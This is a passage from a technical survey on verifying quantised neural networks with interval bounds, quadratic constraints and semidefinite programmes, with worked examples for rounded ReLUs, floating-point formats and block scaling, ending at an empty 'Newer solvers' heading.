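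Yin and colleagues obtain the intervals by passing them through the network layer by layer. If the inputs to a neuron have interval midpoints cⱼ and half-widths rⱼ, a neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b receives a value between

Σwⱼcⱼ + b − Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ  and  Σwⱼcⱼ + b + Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ.

For a quantised network, the verifier must also round both ends of the interval at every quantiser, because the original network's intervals may not contain the quantised values. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.30 and 0.60 and x₂ between −0.10 and 0.20. The real-valued result lies between 0.10 and 0.70. But if x₁ = 0.30 and x₂ = 0.20, both round to 0.25 and the quantised neuron returns 0, which is outside that interval.

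### A ReLU followed by rounding

Let a be the value that enters a ReLU and y = q(max(0, a)) the output after rounding to nearest, with no upper clamp for now. Three constraints hold:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ a − Δ/2,  y(y − a − Δ/2) ≤ 0.

When a is negative, y = 0 and all three inequalities follow immediately. When a is zero or positive, y is non-negative and within Δ/2 of a, so the second factor of the product is at most zero.

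Rounding down violates the usual ReLU constraint y ≥ a, and rounding up violates the other, y(y − a) ≤ 0, as these values for Δ = 1/4 show.

| a | y | y − a (should be ≥ 0) | y(y − a) (should be ≤ 0) | y − a + Δ/2 (is ≥ 0) | y(y − a − Δ/2) (is ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | **−0.10** | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | **0.0125** | 0.175 | −0.0188 |
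| 0.60 | 0.50 | **−0.10** | −0.05 | 0.025 | −0.1125 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | **0.0375** | 0.175 | −0.0563 |

The framework of Li and colleagues can therefore include a rounded ReLU only if the three relaxed constraints replace those for the ReLU itself.

As Δ goes to zero, the relaxed constraints become y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) ≤ 0. The first two make y(y − a) non-negative, so with the third it must be zero, and y is exactly ReLU(a). Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) use this inequality form of the ReLU constraints in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*.

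For a finite step Δ, the constraints are exact when a ≤ −Δ/2, because they allow only y = 0. Just above that point they are loose, and at a = 0 they allow any output up to Δ/2, although the true output is 0. Adding the sector y(2a − y) ≥ 0 removes this slack by forcing y = 0 whenever a ≤ 0. If the hardware truncates instead, the constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ a − Δ and y(y − a) ≤ 0, because truncation never raises a non-negative number.

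An upper clamp at C invalidates y ≥ a − Δ/2 and nothing else. The integer neuron in the first section, with its output step of 0.05, returned 12.75 for a total of 16, but the constraint would have required at least 15.975. The repair is the same as before:

(C − y)(y − a + Δ/2) ≥ 0,  y(C − y) ≥ 0.

Intervals can remove some of these constraints. Khalife and colleagues delete a ReLU from the problem if its input is never positive and replace it with the identity if its input is never negative. With rounding to nearest, the first rule can apply to more neurons, since an input that always stays below Δ/2 also gives 0. The second rule helps less because a neuron whose input is never negative still rounds, so it needs the error band even though the ReLU has no effect.

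Smooth activations need one more variable, for the unrounded value. For tanh, the verifier can keep t = tanh(a) with whatever constraints it has for tanh and apply the error band to y − t.

### Logarithmic levels

A uniform step wastes precision on large numbers if only the relative error matters. In the logarithmic quantisers of Fu and Xie, each positive level is ρ times the next larger one, with ρ between 0 and 1. The negative levels mirror the positive ones.

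Take two neighbouring levels L and ρL. The quantiser switches between them at the midpoint, t = (1 + ρ)L/2. Just above t the ratio of output to input is L/t = 2/(1 + ρ), and just below it is ρL/t = 2ρ/(1 + ρ). These are the extreme ratios, because moving away from t in either direction brings the input closer to its output level. Defining

δ = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

turns the two ratios into 1 + δ and 1 − δ. The quantiser therefore lies in the sector with those slopes:

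(q − (1 − δ)x)((1 + δ)x − q) ≥ 0.

Substituting q = x + e reduces this to e² ≤ δ²x², so the error is at most a fraction δ of the input. If the levels are powers of two, ρ = 1/2 and δ = 1/3. As ρ approaches 1, the levels get closer together and δ goes to 0, so a larger ρ means a finer quantiser. *Data-Driven Superstabilization of Linear Systems under Quantization* (Miller, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas but incorrectly describes a larger ρ as a coarser quantiser.

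The sector holds for arbitrarily small inputs only because the levels continue towards zero without end. A format with finitely many values has a smallest positive one, so the sector fails for inputs below some threshold, where, as Fu and Xie note, the quantiser needs a default output.

### Floating-point formats

Floating-point formats are roughly logarithmic for large numbers and uniform near zero. The 4-bit format E2M1 is small enough to work through by hand. Its name stands for two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, and the remaining bit is the sign. Rouhani and colleagues define the magnitude for exponent field E and mantissa bit M as 2ᴱ⁻¹(1 + M/2) when E is 1, 2 or 3, and as M/2 when E is 0. This gives

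0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6.

With rounding to nearest, the thresholds are the midpoints between neighbours. From 1 upwards they are:

| Threshold | Rounds down to | Ratio | Rounds up to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.800 | 1.5 | 1.200 |
| 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.857 | 2 | 1.143 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.800 | 3 | 1.200 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0.857 | 4 | 1.143 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.800 | 6 | 1.200 |

For magnitudes from 1 to 6, the sector therefore has slopes 0.8 and 1.2, or equivalently e² ≤ x²/25. The specification requires support for rounding ties to the value whose last bit is even. This rule determines the output exactly at a threshold but does not change the sector. Below 1, the values 0, 0.5 and 1 are evenly spaced and the error is at most 0.25. The sector fails there, since 0.3 rounds to 0.5, a ratio of 1.67.

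A verifier can use whichever constraint fits if it knows that x stays on one side of 1. Otherwise it needs an inequality that holds on both sides, and the sum of the two limits works:

e² ≤ 1/16 + x²/25 for |x| ≤ 6.

At x = 1.25 this allows an error of 0.35, while the true maximum is 0.25. A single error band for the whole range would have to allow an error of 1, because that error occurs at x = 5.

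The same calculation works for other formats. With m mantissa bits, the relative error is largest at the first threshold after a power of two, where it is δ = 1/(2ᵐ⁺¹ + 1). For m = 0 this is 1/3, the same as for logarithmic levels at powers of two. The table gives δ for the formats in the specification. "Normal" numbers are those with a non-zero exponent field.

| Format | Bits | Relative error δ | Smallest normal number | Largest error below it | Largest value |
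|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2M1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/4 | 6 |
| E2M3 | 6 | 1/17 | 1 | 1/16 | 7.5 |
| E3M2 | 6 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 28 |
| E4M3 | 8 | 1/17 | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 448 |
| E5M2 | 8 | 1/9 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 2⁻¹⁷ | 57,344 |

For each row, e² is at most δ²x² plus the square of the value in the fifth column, provided |x| does not exceed the format's largest value. When |x| is larger, the clamping constraints apply only if the hardware clamps. The 8-bit formats also have an overflow mode that returns infinity or "not a number", which no inequality of this kind can describe.

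Current software supports these formats. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging trained networks, added E2M1 in version 1.18.0 for a limited set of operators. The *fp4_utils* module in Modular's inference library lists the E2M1 values given above. In June 2026 the board of the Khronos Group (2026), a consortium that sets graphics standards, approved an extension that adds E2M1, both 6-bit formats and a scaled 8-bit integer format to SPIR-V, an intermediate language for programs on graphics processors. These examples don't show how many deployed networks use 4-bit arithmetic, but a verifier that handles only uniform steps will not cover formats that standard tools now accept.

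### Steps that depend on the data

Many quantised networks compute the scale at run time. One common rule for 8-bit integers is to divide the largest magnitude in an array by 127, so that the largest entry just fits. The step Δ then depends on the network's input.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the largest activation is 2.54 at the input of interest and reaches 5.08 elsewhere in the region, so the step varies between 0.02 and 0.04. An error band based on 0.02 would not hold in part of the region, so the proof needs the largest step, 0.04. The intervals described above give an upper bound on every magnitude in the array. Dividing that bound by 127 gives an upper bound on the step. One activation with a wide interval therefore loosens the error band for the whole array.

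A verifier can also keep the dependence on the data. The largest squared entry of an array v is at most the sum of all the squared entries, so for rounding to nearest every error satisfies

eᵢ² ≤ (v₁² + … + vₙ²) / (4 · 127²).

This quadratic constraint does not include a bound on the region. It works well if one entry dominates, but if all n entries have the same magnitude, it overestimates the step by a factor of √n.

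The sector q(2x − q) ≥ 0 holds for any step Δ. Monotonicity holds within one array but can fail between two network inputs that produce different steps. For example, 0.110 rounds to 0.12 when the step is 0.04, while the larger value 0.115 rounds to 0.10 when the step is 0.05.

Block scaling applies the same idea to small groups. In the 4-bit format MXFP4, 32 numbers in E2M1 share one scale X, which is a power of two. Rouhani and colleagues give this conversion rule:

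1. Take the largest power of two that does not exceed the largest magnitude in the block.
2. Divide it by 4, the largest power of two that E2M1 can represent. The result is X.
3. Divide every number in the block by X and round it to E2M1, clamping anything too large to ±6.

The largest scaled magnitude is at least 4 and less than 8, so the clamp at 6 can reduce the entry that determined the scale. If a block's largest entry is 3.9, the largest power of two not above it is 2, so the scale X is 0.5 and the scaled entry is 7.8. This clamps to 6, and the block stores 3.0. If the entry grows to 4.1, X becomes 1 and the block stores 4.0. This small change also doubles the stored value of another entry in the block, fixed at 0.3, from 0.25 to 0.5, because the step has doubled.

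To cover the clamp, the sector needs a wider lower side. The slope 0.8 is valid up to a scaled magnitude of 7.5, where 6/7.5 = 0.8, but near 8 the ratio falls to 0.75. For an entry v with stored value v + e, the constraint becomes

e² ≤ X²/16 + v²/16,

and the proof again uses the largest X over the region. The specification permits other ways of choosing the scale, so a verifier has to know which algorithm the program runs.

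### One-bit quantisers

In a binarised network, each activation is y = sign(x), either −1 or 1. In the language of sectors this is a difficult case, because the only threshold is at the origin and no finite upper slope exists. But two constraints describe the function exactly, apart from allowing either output at x = 0:

y² = 1,  xy ≥ 0.

In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) built a semidefinite programme on these two constraints, to their knowledge the first for binarised networks. They also proved that, for every binarised network with at least two hidden layers, there is a linear objective on which linear programming gives a tighter bound than a semidefinite programme using the two constraints alone.

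For example, a single neuron with x = 1 has a true output of 1, but a semidefinite programme with these two constraints can prove only y ≥ 0. The pair y = 1 and y = −1 satisfies both constraints on average, so by the averaging test used earlier no better bound is possible.

The repair is to supply products that are already true. Yang and colleagues replace xy ≥ 0 with

(y + 1)x ≥ 0,  (y − 1)x ≥ 0.

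At x = 1 the second now gives y ≥ 1. If the input lies between l and u, they also add

(1 + y)(u − x) ≥ 0,  (1 − y)(x − l) ≥ 0.

Adding (1 + y)(u − x) to (y − 1)x gives u(1 + y) − 2x ≥ 0, which is one of the two inequalities in the linear programme. The other follows in the same way. With the extra products, the semidefinite bound is never worse than the linear one. For every quantiser in this section, constraints that describe the function exactly can still give a weak relaxation, and redundant products can strengthen it.

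Yang and colleagues tested the method on 100 images of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to half a grey level out of 255, linear programming certified 31 images, the semidefinite programme certified 60, and an exact solver certified 94. At 1.5 grey levels, the counts were 0, 6 and 12, and the exact solver took an average of 428 seconds per image, against 38 for the semidefinite programme. The semidefinite programme's average was lower partly because it failed quickly on some images. At one grey level, the exact solver was faster on the 21 images that the semidefinite programme certified, taking 1.4 seconds against 8.2.

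These constraints are also useful for quantisers with more bits. If an input interval contains a single threshold t, the output takes only two values, p and p + Δ. Then 2(q − p)/Δ − 1 equals the sign of x − t, and the one-bit constraints describe the quantiser exactly over that interval. A staircase with several thresholds is a weighted sum of such signs plus a constant. E2M1 would need 14 signs per number and an 8-bit integer 255, so encoding every threshold this way is plausible only for very low bit widths.

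### Fitting constraints to a function

Each constraint so far required someone to notice a property and prove it. Khalife and colleagues automate this with a two-stage method that works for any function of one variable on a bounded range.

To find candidate constraints, the program first samples points on and off the function's graph. It then searches for the six coefficients of a quadratic expression in x and y that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at the others. This search is a convex problem that penalises points where the expression has the wrong sign. Concentrating the samples on part of the graph, such as a corner, produces a constraint that is tight there.

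A candidate that is correct at the samples may fail between them, so the second stage tries to prove that it holds over the whole range. The program writes the candidate as a sum of squares plus the inequalities that define the graph, each multiplied by a sum of squares. This treats the graph exactly for functions made of polynomial pieces, while others, such as tanh, require a polynomial approximation and a bound on its error. Khalife and colleagues also checked their constraints with automated logic solvers, and the saturation constraints in the proof assistant Rocq.

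For tanh networks with random weights, the usual sector and output limit gave output intervals 39 to 95 per cent wider than the fitted constraints did. But the fitted constraints use nine multipliers per neuron instead of two, and the sector and output limit took 40 to 95 per cent less time. Fitting also produced five constraints for a clamp at ±1 on inputs from −5 to 5. In a model of a car's active suspension, these gave a tighter bound on the state than a sector bound already tightened for that input range.

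The method should suit quantisers well, because a quantiser on a bounded range is a staircase with finitely many flat pieces. On each piece q is constant, so a candidate inequality is quadratic in x alone and can be checked exactly. If the coefficient of x² is not positive, it is enough to check the two ends of each piece, which takes at most 512 evaluations for an 8-bit quantiser.

The E2M1 constraint e² ≤ 1/16 + x²/25 can serve as a small test. Searching for the smallest workable coefficients gives approximately

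e² ≤ 0.0602 + 0.0376x²,

and checking the seven positive thresholds confirms it for |x| ≤ 6. Both coefficients are smaller than the earlier 0.0625 and 0.04, but not by much. For uniform 8-bit rounding the gain would probably be small too, since the error band already follows the staircase to within half a step. The method looks more promising for rounded versions of curved functions, such as a lookup table for tanh, where fitting the staircase directly would avoid the extra variable for the unrounded value.

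Khalife and colleagues do not try any of this. Their examples are tanh, saturation and the ReLU, and they do not mention quantisers in their list of future work. It is unclear whether anyone else has applied the method to quantisers.

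## Building the semidefinite programme that bounds quantisation error

The smallest quantised network has one input, one weight c and no activation function. The original computes cx, the quantised version computes c·q(x), and their outputs differ by ce. Solving this case by hand shows what the sector bound and the error band each contribute to a proof.

### One weight, solved by hand

Suppose the quantiser truncates with Δ = 1/4 and the input satisfies |x| ≤ 1. A proof can then draw on three facts:

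1 − x² ≥ 0,  q(x − q) ≥ 0,  1/16 − e² ≥ 0.

The three expressions represent the input range, the sector and the band. The table gives a proof of each bound for c = 1, in which the coefficients of these expressions are the multipliers and the remaining term is a square. For any other weight c, the bounds scale with |c| and the multipliers with c².

| Quantity | Rounding constraint | Proof | Bound |
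|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | Sector | 1 − e² = (1 − x²) + 2q(x − q) + q² | 1 |
| Error e | Band | 1/16 − e² ≥ 0 is the band itself | 0.25 |
| Output q | Sector | 1 − q² = (1 − x²) + 2q(x − q) + e² | 1 |
| Output q | Band | 25/16 − q² = (5/4)(1 − x²) + 5(1/16 − e²) + (x/2 − 2e)² | 1.25 |

No other multipliers give tighter bounds, because the point x = 1, q = 0 satisfies the sector with an error of 1, and the point x = 1, e = 1/4 satisfies the band with an output of 1.25. The real quantiser has errors arbitrarily close to 0.25 and a largest output of 1. The band therefore bounds the error exactly and the sector bounds the output range exactly, but each gives a loose bound on the other quantity.

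The sector gives the same error bound, |c|, for every step size Δ. Scaling both x and q by a factor t multiplies q(x − q) by t², which preserves its sign. Changing the step size of a truncating quantiser only rescales its graph in this way, so every step size satisfies the same sector inequality, which does not contain Δ. A proof built from the sector and the input range must also cover the coarsest quantiser in the sector, which outputs 0 for every input. Truncation with any Δ above 1 outputs 0 throughout this region, and its error reaches |c|.

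Halving the input quantiser's step while holding everything else fixed is a quick check of an implementation. If the error bound does not change, the programme is probably missing the band.

To let a solver find the multipliers, write v = (x, q, 1) and look for the smallest γ with (x − q)² ≤ γ. Give the input range, sector and band the multipliers τ, σ and β. Adding the weighted constraints to (x − q)² − γ produces a quadratic expression in v with the matrix

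[ 1 − τ − β, β + σ/2 − 1, 0 ; β + σ/2 − 1, 1 − β − σ, 0 ; 0, 0, τ + β/16 − γ ].

The proof works if this matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The bottom-right entry then requires γ ≥ τ + β/16. Choosing β = 1 and τ = σ = 0 makes the upper block zero and gives γ = 1/16, the square of the band's error bound of 0.25. Without the band, β is 0 and the top-left entry requires τ ≥ 1, so γ cannot be less than 1. At τ = 1 that entry is zero, so the entry beside it must also be zero, which gives σ = 2. These are the multipliers in the first row of the table.

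### Two networks in one matrix

Li and colleagues' programme has the same structure but also includes the hidden neurons of both networks. As before, subscript 1 refers to the original network and subscript 2 to the quantised one.

1. Stack the variables in one vector, η = (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, 1). Here x₂ = q(x₁), and y₁ and y₂ list every hidden activation in each network. With one input and ten neurons per layer, η has 23 entries for one hidden layer and 83 for four.
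2. Describe the input region. A coordinate between l and u satisfies (u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0. The weighted sum of these products has the form ηᵀPη ≥ 0, where the entries of P depend linearly on the multipliers.
3. Describe the activation functions. Their constraints involve the values a₁ and a₂ that enter the neurons, and these are not in η. But each layer's a is a weight matrix times the previous layer's activations plus a bias, so a fixed matrix E converts η into μ = (a₁, a₂, y₁, y₂, 1). A constraint μᵀΛμ ≥ 0 then becomes ηᵀEᵀΛEη ≥ 0.
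4. Describe the input rounding with the sector and the band, which together give a matrix R with ηᵀRη ≥ 0.
5. Write the target as a quadratic expression that must not be positive: ‖f₁ − f₂‖² − γ − γ₁‖x₁‖² − γ₂‖x₂‖² − γₓ‖x₁ − x₂‖². The outputs are linear in the last hidden layer, so this equals ηᵀGη for a matrix G that depends linearly on the four γ coefficients.
6. Minimise a weighted sum of the γ coefficients, subject to P + R + EᵀΛE + G being negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are below zero.

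The unknowns are the multipliers and the γ coefficients. The weights of both networks are fixed numbers inside E and G.

Any solution is a certificate. Take an input in the region, run both networks on it and collect the values in η. This vector is not zero, because its last entry is 1, so negative definiteness gives

ηᵀPη + ηᵀRη + ηᵀEᵀΛEη + ηᵀGη < 0.

The first three terms are non-negative because real networks satisfy the constraints. The fourth term must therefore be negative, which gives the error bound. The γ coefficients need not be minimal for this argument to hold, so a solver that stops early with valid multipliers still returns a sound but looser bound.

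The paper has two misprints that affect any implementation of the programme. The conversion in step 3 appears as η = Eμ, but the formulas that follow need μ = Eη. More seriously, the printed matrix for the target gives the squared output difference the same sign as the γ terms. With that sign, the target expression could never be positive, and the programme would certify error bounds arbitrarily close to zero for any two networks. The published bounds are far from zero, so the code behind them presumably has the correct sign.

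### One number or four

The four γ coefficients allow the bound to vary with the input. A user who wants a single number for the whole region can fix γ₁, γ₂ and γₓ at zero and lose nothing. For one input between −1 and 1, for example,

γ₁x₁² = γ₁ − γ₁(1 − x₁²).

The term γ₁x₁² can therefore move into the constant if the multiplier of the input constraint rises by γ₁. The same works for the γ₂ term, and for the γₓ term with the band constraint. This loses the smaller bound near the origin, where the quadratic terms vanish.

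Some of the listed constraints are also unnecessary. Li and colleagues add joint constraints on the sum and difference of the two inputs, which for inputs between −1 and 1 are 4 − (x₁ + x₂)² ≥ 0 and 4 − (x₁ − x₂)² ≥ 0. But

4 − (x₁ + x₂)² = 2(1 − x₁²) + 2(1 − x₂²) + (x₁ − x₂)²,

and the identity for the difference only swaps the sign inside the last square. The separate input constraints already imply both, as they do for any other interval once its midpoint is shifted to zero. Dropping these multipliers makes the programme smaller without weakening it.

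### Where activation rounding would enter

In the published programme, y₂ holds exact ReLU outputs, because Li and colleagues leave out activation rounding and clamping.

The obvious way to add rounding to nearest is to give y₂ the rounded-ReLU constraints from the previous section, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ a₂ − Δ/2 and y₂(y₂ − a₂ − Δ/2) ≤ 0. The vector η stays the same length, and the result is sound but can be surprisingly loose.

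For a neuron with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and Δ = 1/4, the original's activation is 1, and the three constraints keep y₂ between 0.875 and 1.125, an error of at most 0.125. The averaging test used earlier shows that a semidefinite programme cannot prove this limit. The values 0.407 and 1.343 for y₂ satisfy the constraints on average, up to rounding, and their root-mean-square error is 0.484. No choice of multipliers for these constraints can give a smaller bound, so the programme overestimates this neuron's error by a factor of almost four.

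Adding a variable r = max(0, a₂) for the activation before rounding avoids the problem. The exact ReLU constraints apply to r, and the rounded value is y₂ = r + e, with the band e² ≤ Δ²/4. At a₂ = 1 the ReLU constraints force r = 1 even on average, and the provable error falls to 0.125. The extra variable adds one entry to η for every neuron, which takes the four-layer example from 83 entries to 123. A neuron whose input is never negative doesn't need it, because the band can apply directly to y₂ − a₂. Clamping requires the product constraints derived for a limited range, applied to the same rounded value.

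### Results on random networks

Li and colleagues tested the programme on randomly generated ReLU networks with one input, one output and ten neurons per layer. For each depth they averaged over 100 networks. The inputs were 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, and the quantiser had two fractional bits, so Δ = 1/4. They solved the programmes with MOSEK, a commercial solver.

They measured tightness with T, which they define as the logarithm of the squared error minus the logarithm of the bound. A valid bound is at least as large as the squared error, so T should be zero or negative. Every T in their table is positive, so they evidently subtracted in the other order. With the order reversed, a bound on the absolute error is exp(T/2) times the actual error. The table shows this factor for both the average T and the smallest T, which belongs to the input with the tightest bound.

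| Hidden layers | Constant term γ | Mean T | Bound ÷ error, from mean T | Bound ÷ error, tightest input | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 2.72 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 27.7 | 3.90 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 559 | 4.60 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 10,893 | 6.01 | 20.2 | 7.0 | 87.8 |

γ rises with depth both because the errors grow and because the bound loosens. From one layer to four, √γ grows by a factor of about 68, while the ratio of bound to error grows by a factor of about 5. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from larger errors in deeper random networks, so practitioners can infer little from it about trained ones.

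The mean T probably makes the method look worse than it is, because T becomes very large at inputs where the two networks give almost identical outputs, however good the bound is. The smallest T, found at the tightest input, is a fairer guide to the worst case, since the largest bound over the region must be at least that many times the largest error. For four layers, the worst-case bound was therefore typically at least seven times the worst error on the tested inputs. The guarantee is still valid, but few designers could allow for seven times the real error.

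The main cause is probably the relaxation of the ReLU layers, where the slack from each layer passes into the next, rather than the rounding inequalities. In a separate experiment, the same programme compared pairs of unrelated random networks with no quantiser. The mean T still rose from 3.37 with one layer to 7.18 with four, much as it did with quantisation.

A further test varied the step size for networks with two hidden layers. The paper lists values of 2 to 32 for Δ, which are presumably numbers of steps per unit, so the step itself runs from 1/2 down to 1/32. Li and colleagues report that the error and the bound fell at similar rates as the quantiser became finer. A programme without the band could not have produced this result, because its allowance for input rounding would not have shrunk. They also describe the largest bound as close to the largest error, though the table gives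 a ratio of at least 2.5 at two layers.

All of this evidence comes from networks with random weights and at most 40 hidden neurons. There seems to be no published test of the programme on a trained network. The most closely related work is by Drummond and colleagues, who use the same kinds of constraint but treat the weights of a smaller network as unknowns, choosing them to minimise its worst-case difference from a larger network.

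### Constraints that link the two networks

An error bound depends on constraints that involve both networks. For example, a single neuron with weight 1 and bias 0 computes y₁ = max(0, x) in the original network and y₂ = max(0, x + e) in the quantised one, where truncation gives |e| ≤ 1/4. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 1/4.

Now suppose the programme has the input range, the band and the usual ReLU constraints for each neuron separately. Consider these two points:

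- x = 1, e = 1/4, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 5/4
- x = −1, e = −1/4, y₁ = 0, y₂ = −5/4

Each point violates a ReLU constraint, but the pair satisfies all of them on average, and the outputs differ by 1.25 at both points. The programme therefore cannot prove any error bound below 1.25, which is five times the correct value. None of its constraints forces the two neurons to be on the same side of zero.

The missing information is in the cross terms y₁(y₂ − a₂) ≥ 0 and y₂(y₁ − a₁) ≥ 0. They hold because a ReLU's output is never negative and never below its input. With a₁ = x and a₂ = x + e, they give

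1/16 − (y₁ − y₂)² = (1/16 − e²) + 2y₁(y₂ − a₂) + 2y₂(y₁ − a₁) + (a₁ − a₂ − y₁ + y₂)²,

where the identity uses the ReLU equations y₁(y₁ − a₁) = 0 and y₂(y₂ − a₂) = 0. Every term on the right is non-negative, so the bound drops to 0.25.

Drummond and colleagues remark that such cross terms are less familiar than the other ReLU constraints. Li and colleagues include them in their programme, with a separate multiplier for every pair of neurons, one from each network. This requires three square arrays of multipliers (for the two products above and for y₁y₂ ≥ 0), or 4,800 multipliers when each network has 40 neurons.

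The cross terms also make the slope restriction redundant for exact ReLUs. For slopes between 0 and 1, the restriction is

(y₁ − y₂)((a₁ − a₂) − (y₁ − y₂)) ≥ 0.

Expanding the left-hand side and applying the two ReLU equations gives y₁(y₂ − a₂) + y₂(y₁ − a₁). The slope multipliers can therefore be dropped if the programme includes the cross terms. For a smaller programme, an implementer can instead drop the cross terms and keep a single slope constraint for each pair of corresponding neurons.

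If the quantised network rounds its activations and y₂ is the rounded value, one cross term has to change. For rounding to nearest, it becomes y₁(y₂ − a₂ + Δ/2) ≥ 0, because the original term, without Δ/2, is no longer valid. If the extra variable r represents the unrounded activation, the original cross terms hold between y₁ and r.

### Constraints between neurons of the same network

All neurons in a network usually share the same activation function, so a slope restriction also holds between any two of them. A network with forty neurons has 780 such pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues found these pairwise constraints particularly effective for deep networks, because they relate neurons in different layers. The ReLU matrix that Li and colleagues write out pairs only neurons from different networks, so constraints between neurons in the same network would be a natural addition.

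In 2024, Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterised every purely quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. A candidate constraint is valid exactly when 2ⁿ matrices, one for each pattern of positive and negative inputs, are all copositive. A matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is non-negative for every vector without negative entries, which is a weaker condition than having no negative eigenvalue. For constraints that compare two inputs to the same layer, the number of matrices is 4ⁿ. Ten neurons would need 1,024 conditions in the first case and more than a million in the second, so the complete sets are used mainly to obtain smaller families of constraints.

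One such family consists of products of two non-negative quantities. Besides the cross terms above, it contains

(yᵢ − aᵢ)(yⱼ − aⱼ) ≥ 0

for any two neurons i and j. This product is missing from the list of Li and colleagues, and adding it would not lengthen η.

Another family came as a surprise. Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that slope restrictions for individual neurons captured everything there was to know about differences between two inputs. They then found examples with tighter bounds and traced them to a new inequality. If the inputs of two neurons change by s and t, and their outputs change by s′ and t′, then

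(s − t)² + 2s′t′ ≥ 0.

When s and t have the same sign, so do s′ and t′, and both terms are non-negative. When the signs differ, each output changes by no more than its input, so s′t′ ≥ st and the expression is at least s² + t². The two networks in an error bound use the same ReLU, so the inequality also applies to the differences between their corresponding neurons. The examples that show its value are small and academic, and its effect on a quantisation bound is unknown.

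In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend fuller constraint sets to recurrent networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next. Their constraints link activations at different times, and they prove that a longer time window never worsens the best bound. They tested the constraints on one simple network without quantisation.

Interval bounds take little computation and can also tighten the programme. If they show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative over the region, one of the ReLU's inequalities becomes an equation. Fazlyab and colleagues then let the corresponding multiplier take either sign, which gives the solver a larger set of multipliers to choose from. To bound quantisation error, the verifier has to check the input's sign separately in each of the two networks, because rounding can make it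 cross zero in one and not in the other.

### What the programme costs

Li and colleagues give the cost of programmes of this kind as growing with n⁶ in time and n⁴ in memory, where n is the number of neurons. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023), in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, give a more detailed formula that shows where these powers come from. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the interior of the set of allowed solutions. Each iteration takes time of order

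n³m + n²m² + m³

and memory of order n² + m². In this formula n is the side of the largest matrix and m is the number of equality constraints after conversion to the solver's standard form. If m grows like n², the largest terms are n⁶ and n⁴.

The cross terms between neurons make the error bound useful, but including all of them means the semidefinite programme takes more computation to solve, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Linking each neuron only to its counterpart in the other network requires far fewer multipliers.

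The run times of Li and colleagues approach the predicted n⁶ growth as the networks get larger. Going from one layer to two doubles the number of neurons and multiplies the time by 4, which is roughly n² growth. The exponent rises to about 4.3 between two and three layers, and to about 5.2 between three and four. If the time grew as n⁶ from there, increasing the network from 40 neurons to 400 would multiply the time by a million, from 88 seconds to almost three years, and the memory by 10,000.

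### Exploiting the layers

One way to reduce the cost is to use the fact that each layer depends directly only on the layer before it. Lan and colleagues explain this for the formulation in which the solver works with a matrix of products rather than with multipliers. Let v contain a 1 and all the network's activations, and let P = vvᵀ. Every quadratic constraint on v is then linear in P. The true P has rank one, and dropping that requirement leaves a convex problem. (The averaging test works for the same reason: the average of vvᵀ over several points is a matrix that satisfies everything except the rank condition.)

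A layer-based relaxation replaces the single large matrix P with a smaller block for each pair of neighbouring layers, plus equations that make the blocks agree where they overlap. For the comparison of two networks with ten neurons per layer, each block would have to hold two layers from each network, so it would be 41 × 41 however many layers the networks had. The side of P, by contrast, grows by 20 with each layer. A constraint between neurons in distant layers doesn't fit into any block, so a designer has to choose between the sparsity and those constraints. The overlap equations also raise m, which offsets some of the gain.

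Lan and colleagues measured the difference on trained networks that classify handwritten digits. They verified robustness rather than an error bound, and the networks were not quantised, so the figures only indicate what size of problem is feasible. The table gives the share of 100 images that each method certified and the average time per image. The second column is an upper limit on that share, since the network misclassified each of the remaining images or an attack found a counterexample for it.

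| Hidden layers | Upper limit | One large matrix | One matrix per pair of layers | Iterated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 neurons | 91% | 52%, 6,760 s | 75%, 1,414 s | 83%, 3,749 s |
| 8 of 100 neurons | 86% | 22%, 2,148 s | 35%, 446 s | 47%, 625 s |
| 7 of 1,024 neurons | 89% | None | 83%, 1,883 s | 86%, 2,509 s |

The layer-based method was faster than the version with one large matrix, and its bound was tighter because it included an additional linear upper bound on each ReLU. The iterated version starts from the layer-based solution and solves further convex problems that push the matrices towards rank one.

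The gap between the second and third rows shows that the outcome depends on more than network size. The largest network was trained to be easy to certify, while the network with eight layers of 100 neurons was not. A quantised network trained only for accuracy may be closer in difficulty to the eight-layer network.

Lan and colleagues also recommend removing neurons that are inactive throughout the region before building the programme. This shrinks the matrix and can help the solver numerically. If the constraints force an activation to be 0, its row in P must be zero, so the set of allowed matrices has no interior for an interior-point method to move through. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) is named after this kind of difficulty.

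### Newer solvers

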